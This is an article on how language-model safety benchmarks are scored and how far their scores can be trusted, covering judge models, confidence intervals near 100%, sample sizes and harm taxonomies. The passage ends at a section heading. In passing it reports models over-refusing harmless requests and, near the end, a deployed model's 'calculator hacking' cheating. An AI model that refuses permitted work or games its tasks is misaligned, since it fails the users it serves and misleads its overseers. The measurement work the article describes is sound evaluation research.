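# Validity and Discriminative Power of Safety Benchmarks for Language Models

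## What a safety benchmark is and what its score is meant to show

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test cases and a procedure for marking each of a model's answers as safe or unsafe. The test cases, or items, are mostly short written prompts. An evaluator runs the same items on each model and reports the share of answers marked safe as its safety score. A model with 495 safe answers out of 500 has a safety score of 99% and an unsafe rate of 1%.

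Safety benchmarks have multiplied quickly. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, 102 of them in 2023 and 2024. The early ones mostly tested for gender bias and other social bias. Later ones also cover toxic language, harmful advice, help with crime, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the share of answers that pass or fail as their main or only measure, and that 68% test isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer.

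Developers cite benchmark scores in the system cards they publish with new models, and independent auditors use the scores when they advise on deployment. Regulators have begun to use them too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, and to the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute.

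### From one prompt to one number

About a quarter of the items in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, ask for copyrighted text, such as a full chapter of a novel. The evaluator sends the prompt to the model and stores the answer. The model might decline to reproduce the chapter and offer a summary instead.

A scorer then labels the answer. The scorer can be a person, a rule that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that", or a classifier, which is a program trained to sort texts into categories. Increasingly, it is a judge model, a second language model that receives the answer, usually the prompt, and written grading instructions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares eight benchmarks, of which two use word-matching scorers and four use language models as judges.

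HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University that includes HarmBench, has two judge models grade each answer on a five-point scale and averages their marks. To report a share of safe answers, someone must choose which marks count as safe. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark, and the average pass rate on HarmBench was 0.67. A laxer cut-off could have raised this rate but not lowered it, even with no change in how the models behaved.

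With a verdict for every item, the rest is arithmetic. Write $x_{mj} = 1$ if model $m$ passes item $j$ and $0$ if it fails. Over $n$ items the safety score is

$$S_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{mj},$$

and the unsafe rate is $1 - S_m$. Every item has the same weight, so a leaked chapter counts for as much as help with a poisoning. HELM Safety goes a step further and averages the HarmBench score with those of four other benchmarks. As Stewart and colleagues point out, two models with the same total can then differ sharply on any particular behaviour.

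Evaluators often collect only one answer per item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did so, as did Khan and Hadfield-Menell, who allowed some randomness in the models' choice of words. Each label therefore describes one answer, not everything the model might have written on another try. The score also depends on the scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat a benchmark as two separable parts, a prompt set and a scorer, where the scorer includes the judge model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold. When they took stored answers to one benchmark's prompts and changed only the scorer, the unsafe rate fell from 97% to about 12%. Comparing two models' safety scores therefore means little unless both were evaluated with the same scorer.

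Evaluators also vary in what they test. The AILuminate benchmark can test either a bare model or a whole system with moderation filters around it, according to its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The model and the full system can get quite different scores.

### What the word "safe" is attached to

An item-level label can describe a prompt, an answer, or an answer read together with its prompt. People use the word "safe" for all three, and the three labels can differ for the same exchange.

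| Prompt | Answer | Prompt alone | Answer alone | Answer given its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a toddler have an adult dose of cough syrup? | "Yes, that's fine." | Harmless | Harmless | Unsafe |
| Give me the full text of this copyrighted chapter. | A refusal | Harmful | Harmless | Safe |
| How do I kill a Python process? | A refusal | Harmless | Harmless | Safe, but unhelpful |

Labeling only the prompt is useful for building a test set or training a filter on users' requests. But the label doesn't reliably predict how a model will reply, and Yu and colleagues cite work in which certain benign prompts drew harmful responses. Labeling only the answer works for finding insults or slurs, which are usually visible without the question. It fails in the cough syrup example, where a three-word answer looks harmless by itself but is dangerous because of what it approves.

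For most harmful-request benchmarks, the label that matters is whether the response is harmful given its prompt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports a "harmless response rate", which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines as the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. A grader must see the request to apply this definition, and even then the verdict can be debatable. In one case from the card, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged many answers of this kind for their procedural detail, including ones that discouraged drug use. A reviewer who puts more weight on harm reduction could reasonably have passed them.

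The question in the last row of the table, "How do I kill a Python process?", is an ordinary one about stopping a computer program. Refusing to answer it doesn't cause the kind of harm the other rows concern, but it still fails the person who asked. Researchers call this failure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful, and they need separate test items to detect it.

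### The main kinds of benchmark

Harmful-request benchmarks, like the copyright item above, count a refusal or a safe redirection as a pass. Over-refusal benchmarks use harmless prompts and count an answer as a pass. A model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests and 0% on over-refusal, so developers tend to report the two together. Anthropic's harmful and benign test sets cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. For five recent Claude models, run without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds before the user's text), the harmless response rate on harmful requests was between 94.67% and 97.09%, and none refused more than 0.59% of the benign requests. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, the harmless response rate of the four models available there was between 98.54% and 99.54%.

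An item in a multiple-choice benchmark might ask what to do first on smelling gas at home, with "light a candle to see better" and "leave the house and call the gas company" among the options. Scoring needs no judgement, since a program compares the chosen letter with a key. Röttger and colleagues counted 24 datasets in this format, compared with 88 made of open-ended chat prompts. The format is easy to score, but a right answer shows only that the model can pick out the safe course of action, not that it would give safe advice unprompted or decline to help somebody cause a leak.

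In agent tasks, the model uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to act as well as write. An item might instruct it to post the same invented restaurant review from twenty accounts. The scorer has to check both what the model wrote and what it did with the tools. Refusal and helpfulness trade off in these tasks too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models evaluated, this model assisted with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

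An item can also be a whole conversation. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, one model plays a user who works towards a harmful goal over several messages. The conversation counts as a pass only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. A rate per conversation is therefore a different quantity from a rate per prompt, even when both are reported as percentages.

### Two models and 500 items

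Suppose we test two models on a benchmark of 500 harmful requests. Model A has a true unsafe rate of 1% and model B has one of 3%. The true rate is the share of unsafe answers a model would give over an unlimited supply of items of the same kind, judged by a scorer that makes no mistakes. The expected number of unsafe answers is $500 \times 0.01 = 5$ for model A and $500 \times 0.03 = 15$ for model B, so the expected safety scores are 99% and 97%. Model B is three times as likely to give an unsafe answer, but the expected scores differ by only two percentage points. Actual counts vary around 5 and 15 from run to run, so a score needs confidence limits, which give the range of true rates that fit the observed count.

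Real scorers make mistakes. Prevalence is the true share of unsafe cases in the set the scorer labels, so if 5 of model A's 500 answers are unsafe, the prevalence is 1%. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the scorer flags, so a scorer that catches 4 of those 5 has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it passes, so if it passes 490 of the 495 safe ones, its specificity is 99%. Even with these fairly high rates, the scorer flags 9 answers, 4 unsafe and 5 safe, when the true number of unsafe answers is 5.

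Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated on an unchanged model. Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the score. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, a word-matching rule that passes every answer containing "I'm sorry" is perfectly reliable because it always gives the same text the same label, but it also passes an answer that apologises and then supplies the forbidden content.

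Any conclusion from a benchmark score concerns a construct, the property the benchmark is meant to measure, such as willingness to help with harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues divide the inference into data, a claim and a warrant. The data are the passes and failures, the claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently, and the warrant is the assumption that this one tendency causes the passes and failures. They adopt the psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict definition of validity, under which a test is valid for a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Without the warrant, the score is a correct count, but nobody has shown what property it measures. For example, the blog post that accompanies HELM Safety describes HarmBench as a measure of how well jailbreaking techniques work, while the leaderboard's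 readers are more likely to take the score as a fact about a model's character.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sets out several forms of evidence for validity. A benchmark's items should cover the domain the construct refers to. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same construct and differ from measures of other things. If the claim concerns behaviour after release, the scores should also predict that behaviour.

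A benchmark's discriminative power is its ability to separate models that differ in safety. A benchmark can have a sound construct and still lack this power. A ceiling effect reduces it, because real differences are hard to see when scores crowd near the maximum. On three of HELM Safety's harmful-request datasets, the models pass 92% to 94% of the items on average, and Stewart and colleagues set these datasets aside as saturated.

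Researchers often check whether two benchmarks put models in the same order by computing a rank correlation. The usual version, Spearman's, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is now the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two orderings, assuming no ties. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If two benchmarks rank five models alike except that two neighbours swap places, $\rho$ is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The calculation discards the scores themselves. A scorer that doubled every model's unsafe rate would leave $\rho$ at 1.

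### Ranking models and meeting a limit

Whether that doubling matters depends on what the score is used for. Someone choosing between models A and B needs to know which has the lower unsafe rate, and an error that inflates both rates by the same factor does not change that. But someone deciding whether model A is fit for release needs to know that its unsafe rate is below an acceptable limit, and a doubled rate is the wrong number to compare with that limit.

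A benchmark can serve one of these purposes and fail the other. Suppose its prompts are unusually devious, and model A fails 10% of them while model B fails 30%. Model A clearly does better, but neither score is the rate at which ordinary users would get unsafe answers. Now suppose the 500 items represent the intended use well, the acceptable limit is 5%, and two models have true unsafe rates of 1.0% and 1.2%. Both should fall far below the limit of 25 failures, but their expected counts are 5 and 6, so the test is poor evidence about which is safer.

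Safety engineers routinely set limits of this kind by stating acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure, as Yu and colleagues describe. The engineers also consider how severe a failure would be, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity. A limit on the unsafe rate therefore usually counts minor and serious failures equally.

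AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines both purposes in one grading scale. Most of its grades compare a system with a reference model, which MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes as a composite of the two best-performing open-weight systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Very Good" if it gives less than 0.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, "Good" from 0.5 to 1.5 times, "Fair" from 1.5 to 3 times, and "Poor" above that. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of under 0.1% violating responses.

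If the reference had an unsafe rate of 1%, model A would be graded Good and model B, at exactly three times that rate, would be graded Fair. Against a less safe reference with a rate of 4%, model A would be graded Very Good and model B Good, though neither would be safer than before. The 0.1% limit does not depend on the reference, and both models exceed it. But 500 items are too few to show that a model meets this limit. A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would still have no failures on 500 items more than a third of the time.

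## What can be concluded when almost every answer is safe

Model A's safety score is an estimate even when every label is right. With a true unsafe rate of 1%, it would be expected to give 5 unsafe answers on a fresh set of 500 items, but it could easily give 2 or 8. Imperfect scorers add to the uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that error estimates in safety and ideology tasks were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored variation between judge models and grading instructions.

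### Error bars near 100%

The standard error is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. If the items are independent of one another, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true unsafe rate and $n$ the number of items. On 500 items this is 0.44 percentage points for model A and 0.76 for model B, whose true rate is 3%. Nobody knows $p$ in practice, so the textbook method puts the observed rate in its place and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side. The result is a 95% confidence interval, which means that 95% of intervals built this way should contain the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the method for language model evaluations in general. For 5 failures in 500 it gives 0.13% to 1.87%.

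The method's errors become obvious when there are fewer failures. One failure in 500 answers gives an interval from −0.19% to 0.59%, although a failure rate can't be negative. No failures give an interval of zero width, which implies that the model is certain never to fail. Negative lower limits also appear in published results. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that the model refused 0.08% of benign requests, plus or minus 0.09%, which puts the lower limit at −0.01%.

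A less visible but more important fault is that a lucky run with few failures both lowers the estimate and shrinks the interval around it. For model A, the nominal 95% interval contains the true 1% only about 87% of the time, and in nearly all of the misses the whole interval lies below 1%, which makes the model look safer than it is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using the textbook method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For safety scores, I would base the cutoff on the number of failures rather than items, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% on 5,000 items also has 5 expected failures, and its interval misses the true rate just as often.

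The Wilson interval repairs most of this. It keeps every value of $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors, computing the standard error from $p$ itself and not from $\hat p$. Solving for $p$ gives, with $z = 1.96$,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 5 failures in 500, the interval runs from 0.43% to 2.32%. The upper limit is farther from the observed 1% than the lower limit is, which is appropriate because the true rate has more room above 1% than below it. For model A, intervals computed this way contain the true rate about 96% of the time.

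The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, avoids the bell-curve approximation. Its upper bound is the rate at which 5 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower bound is the rate at which 5 or more would. The interval here is 0.33% to 2.32%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson, or a Bayesian interval that starts from all rates being equally likely, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. That is a fair complaint when ranking models, but when someone has to show that a model meets a limit, an interval that is too wide seems better than one that is too narrow.

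### No failures at all

Suppose a model passes all $n$ items. If its true unsafe rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Eypasch and colleagues urged surgeons in 1995 to report upper limits for complications they had not yet seen.

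| Items, all passed | 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 61% |

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 items. The upper limit of 0.6% allows for up to 6,000 unsafe answers per million.

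Readers cannot work out any of this from a bare "0%". Zero failures on 20 items is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%, and a developer who rounds to whole percentages might report 0% after 2 failures in 500. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits results published by AI developers, makes the same point about zeros reported without a denominator or a rounding rule. The omission is common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public disclosures and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

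Clean results still have some value as evidence. Kaur measures that value with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two candidate failure rates. On 520 items, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, a clean result is about 14 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But if the candidates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, and a single failure would shift belief toward the higher rate by more than the clean result shifts it toward the lower one. The same calculation gives the number of items needed for a given tolerance for risk. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and initially considers the two candidate rates equally likely. To approve the model, the regulator needs 915 clean items if the candidates are 0.5% and 1%, and 9,204 if they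 are 0.05% and 0.1%.

### How many items it takes to separate two models

If the failures of models A and B are independent, the standard error of the difference between their unsafe rates on 500 items each is

$$\sqrt{0.0044^2 + 0.0076^2} \approx 0.0088,$$

or 0.88 points, so the expected gap of 2 points is 2.3 standard errors. The usual threshold for calling a difference statistically significant is 1.96, and the gap clears it. It does so even though the two models' Wilson intervals overlap at the expected counts (0.4% to 2.3% for A, 1.8% to 4.9% for B). Overlapping intervals are not a test of the difference.

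But 2.3 is only the expected value. In many runs model A will be a little unlucky or model B a little lucky, and the gap will fall short of the threshold. The chance that a test detects a real difference is its power, and here it is about 62%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

items per model. For rates of 1% and 3% this is about 765. For 1% and 2% it is about 2,300, because halving the gap divides the denominator by four, while the numerator falls by only about a quarter. Models with true rates of 1.0% and 1.2% would need about 43,000 items each.

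When almost every answer is safe, models are hard to compare because the differences of interest are also small. A difference of a given size is easier to detect near 100% safe, where random variation is smallest. Telling a 50% failure rate from a 52% one would take about 9,800 items, far more than telling 1% from 3%. Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used evaluation sets, with 250 to 2,100 items, to detect a halving of the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take 4,670 items per model in a two-sided test. Bounding one model's unsafe rate is easier than comparing two models, and seven of the eight sets are large enough that a model with a 1% unsafe rate would rarely give only safe answers.

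Someone who must pick one of two models can act on weaker evidence than a significance test requires. Model A will have fewer failures than model B in about 98% of 500-item runs, whether or not the difference is significant. If the true failure rates are 1.0% and 1.2%, though, the less safe model will have fewer failures in about a third of runs.

### Using the same items for both models

These calculations treat the two models as if they had answered separate sets of items. Normally both answer the same items, and comparing them item by item can make the result much more precise. Only items that one model passes and the other fails provide evidence about which is safer. If the models were equally safe, A would be as likely as B to be the one that failed each of these items.

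The exact McNemar test builds on this. Let $b$ be the number of items that only A fails and $c$ the number that only B fails, with $b < c$. The two-sided p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally safe, is

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

With 5 failures for A and 15 for B, the answer depends on how many they share.

| Items both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | p-value |
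|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 0.04 |

The safety scores are 99% and 97% in every row. In the first row, all ten one-sided failures go the same way, like ten coin tosses that come out alike. The test needs at least six one-sided failures to reach the 5% level, because five tosses all come out alike 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

Miller explains that pairing helps because the variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is positive when two models tend to do poorly on the same items. If B fails every item that A fails, 80% power requires about 385 items instead of 765. For Kaur's halving from 1% to 0.5%, the number drops from 4,670 to about 1,560. Real models will fall somewhere between full overlap and none, and determining where requires the verdict on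 every item, which a table of each model's total doesn't include.

### Related items and repeated answers

Everything so far has counted each item as an independent piece of evidence. Many benchmarks contain families of items, such as one request in ten wordings, and a model that refuses the first wording will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of items by the design effect,

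$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of items per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. Take 500 items made of 50 requests in ten wordings each. If $\rho$ is 0.1, then $D$ is 1.9 and the 500 items are worth about 263. If all wordings of a request always get the same verdict, they are worth 50, and the upper limit after a clean result is 5.8%, not 0.6%.

$\rho$ varies widely between benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a $\rho$ of about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark made by filling templates with different names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, but the share containing the true score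 fell from 99% to 51%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, $\rho$ between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. A set of harmful requests built from a few jailbreak templates is probably more like GSM-Symbolic than SWE-bench Verified, but that is a guess until somebody measures it.

When a very safe model fails no items, or only two, its results show almost nothing about whether failures cluster. Qiu addressed a similar problem on SWE-bench by using the results of ten earlier systems to predict how much the typical later system's score would vary. The predictions were accurate to within 3% for most sampling plans. An evaluator could likewise estimate $\rho$ from the results of less safe models on the same safety items. The extrapolation would be large, because Qiu's systems all solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks.

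Repeated answers to one item are a family too. Whether they help depends on where the failures come from. Model A's 1% could mean that every item has a 1% chance of drawing an unsafe answer. Then ten answers to each of 50 items are as good as 500 items. Or it could mean that 1% of items always draw one and the rest never do, in which case the ten answers are ten copies of the same fact. Miller writes the variance of a score with $K$ answers per item as

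$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is an item's own failure probability and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance of a single answer around it. More answers shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. For a fixed number of answers, an evaluator who wants the average unsafe rate should therefore spend them on new items.

Repeating each request can show which requests are capable of producing a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the likeliest next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% had produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also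 started at 1.6% but ended at 63.9%, so repeated sampling revealed a difference between the two models that the one-answer test did not. The higher percentages count a request even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were refusals, so they are not rates of unsafe answers.

Confusing prompts with answers can make a published figure impossible to use. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. The rate per answer, which is more relevant to users because they receive individual answers, therefore cannot be calculated.

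### A published comparison: Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) on requests that violate its usage policy. The earlier Claude Opus 4 scored 97.27% (± 0.43%). These correspond to unsafe rates of 1.24% and 2.73%, close to the 1% and 3% of models A and B.

The results table omits the number of prompts and the meaning of the ±. If the ± is a 95% interval, the margin on the difference is $\sqrt{0.29^2 + 0.43^2} \approx 0.52$ points. The 1.49-point gap then has a plausible range of about 1.0 to 2.0 points and equals 5.6 standard errors. If the ± is a single standard error, the gap equals 2.9 standard errors. Either way, chance in the selection of independent items is not a believable explanation for the gap.

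Some of the missing numbers can be estimated from the reported margins. If the ± is a 95% interval, the binomial formula gives about 5,500 answers for each model. The card also splits the results by whether the model reasoned at length before answering, and those margins fit about 2,770 answers in each mode. Anthropic probably ran the same prompts once in each mode. If so, the answers come in pairs, and the standard errors could be too small by a factor of up to 1.4, which would still leave the gap between the models at 4 standard errors. Larger groups of similar prompts could mean the standard errors are even further off, but the design effect would have to exceed 8 to make the difference insignificant. If the ± is instead a single standard error, a design effect of a little over 2 would be enough. Pairing the two models' results item by item would probably strengthen the comparison.

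So the improvement over Opus 4 looks real for this set of English prompts, with the unsafe rate falling by slightly more than half. Smaller differences in the same table are less certain. Opus 4.1 did 0.61 points better with extended reasoning than without it, barely more than the 0.58-point margin on that difference. The over-refusal rates on benign requests, 0.08% and 0.05%, do not distinguish the models.

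### How many items AILuminate's top grade needs

MLCommons grades a system "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are violating. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this fixed limit takes at least 2,995 items without a single violation. Even a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 2,995 items without a violation only 22% of the time.

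The official test has 12,000 private prompts per language. A system can have up to 6 violations in 12,000 prompts and still keep the one-sided 95% upper limit below 0.1%. The system at 0.05% would have 6 or fewer about 61% of the time, and the test would need nearly 20,000 prompts to raise its chance of passing to 80%. If the grade depends only on the observed share, however, a system can have as many as 11 violations and still earn it. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.1% does not qualify, but it would have 11 or fewer violations 46% of the time.

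MLCommons also grades systems on each of the benchmark's 12 hazard categories. If the prompts are spread evenly, each category has 1,000. A system that gives no unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts could still have a true unsafe rate of up to 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a perfect record is therefore too little evidence, at that confidence level, that a system deserves "Excellent" for its answers about weapons, for example. At such low rates, a few mislabelled answers would also decide the grade.

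### Behaviours too rare for the test set

A pass shows that one answer was safe, but not how close the model came to giving an unsafe one. Two recent methods are designed to estimate this.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate for each test query the probability $p$ that it draws out a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that the largest value of $-\log(-\log p)$ should grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They therefore fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to much larger numbers of queries. From 900 queries they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is crude by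 ordinary standards, but more informative than a clean result on 900 queries, which gives no estimate of the worst among 90,000. The method depends heavily on ten data points, and the researchers checked it only up to a thousandfold extrapolation, with test and deployment queries drawn from the same source.

Angell and colleagues estimate the failure probability of a single query with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to create a version that misbehaves often, sample answers $x_i$ from this version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

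$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The weights cancel the distortion, a technique called importance sampling. It matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. Outsiders can't apply it to a model whose internals they cannot reach.

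### What the items are a sample of

Every interval in this discussion assumes that the items were drawn at random from a larger population. Miller states this assumption explicitly and calls the population hypothetical, infinite and unseen. But people wrote the items of a safety benchmark, or collected them because they looked dangerous, rather than sampling them at random from users' requests. The interval therefore describes only further items of the same kind, and 0 failures in 5,000 sets no limit on the unsafe rate in use. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a model's failures could all lie in a region of inputs that the test almost never reaches but users reach constantly. For this reason, Yu and colleagues advise benchmark authors to write "observed frequency" instead of "probability".

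I think the objection is correct and limits the claim, but the calculation is still useful. If a gap could be noise even among items of the same kind, it is not evidence about anything wider. One can also treat the 500 items as the complete set instead of a sample from an imagined population. The only remaining uncertainty is then the randomness in the models' answers, and "A failed 5 and B failed 15" is very nearly a plain fact about those 500 items only.

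The direct remedy is to sample from real use, which also allows for use-weighted rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, the researchers set out to detect any new misbehaviour that occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high requires 100,000 conversations without the misbehaviour.

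Their largest error for that model was in predicting a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

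## How test items are chosen and labelled

OpenAI took test cases from its users' conversations, but most people who build safety benchmarks don't have access to such data. Röttger and colleagues found very few datasets made from natural exchanges with a language model. Builders instead decide what counts as harm, write or collect prompts, drop the doubtful ones, label the rest and publish the result. Each of these steps favours requests so plainly harmful that nearly all current models refuse them.

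HarmBench and SORRY-Bench test models with prompts that the builders decided in advance a model should refuse, and a scorer judges each answer. BeaverTails, WildGuardTest and ToxicChat also contain stored answers with human verdicts, and researchers often use these datasets to train or test scorers. A wrong label on a prompt distorts models' scores directly, while a wrong label on a stored answer distorts them indirectly by making a scorer look better or worse than it is.

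### Deciding what counts as harm

Benchmark builders first draw up a harm taxonomy, a list of the categories that the items should cover. They often base it on the rules that AI companies set for their users. For example, HarmBench's behaviours come from a summary of the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection, according to *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026). These policies are a sensible place to start because they state what the companies want their models to refuse. But the companies also train their models to follow the policies, so an item taken from one tests a case that the developer already had in mind.

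Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test only risks that the builders defined beforehand, with fixed triggers such as a stock jailbreak. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already understand. Five test for problems known from other areas of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The 170 benchmarks will probably give similar scores to a model that has developed a new kind of failure and one that hasn't. Only 72 of the 210 include an explicit statement of what they leave out.

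*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has one of the better-documented taxonomies. It merged the categories of ten earlier datasets and split vague ones, such as "illegal activities", into narrower ones, such as fraud and animal-related crimes. GPT-4 then sorted the old prompts into the new categories. Four authors reviewed every prompt that fitted nowhere and decided whether to add or divide a category, and they repeated the process until all four agreed that no changes were needed. An early version had 45 categories and 450 items (*Cannot or Should Not?*, 2024). The later version has 44 categories with ten items each.

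The sorting also showed that the earlier datasets covered categories unevenly, with prompts about fraud more than three times as common as prompts about self-harm. Since every item has the same weight in a safety score, the mix of categories can determine which model looks safer. Suppose model C gives unsafe answers to 1% of fraud prompts and 6% of self-harm prompts, while model D does so for 3% and 1%. On 300 fraud prompts and 100 self-harm prompts, C looks safer, with 9 expected failures to D's 10. On 200 of each, D looks safer, with 8 expected failures to C's 14.

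Using equal numbers of items per category removes this distortion, but estimates are imprecise when each category is small. With only ten items in each, a model that passes all the self-harm items could still have a true unsafe rate of up to 26% in that category, at the 95% confidence level.

A fine-grained taxonomy also brings in categories on which developers disagree. All but a handful of the 50-odd models that Xie and colleagues tested refused most harassment requests, so those items did little to separate them. By contrast, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. Items on legal advice therefore separate models well, but they do so by company policy. Someone who considers ordinary legal advice harmless would call the same refusals over-refusal. Adding disputed categories can thus raise a benchmark's discriminative power while weakening its validity as a measure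 of safety. Xie and colleagues address this by letting users of the benchmark ignore categories that they consider permissible.

### Writing and collecting the prompts

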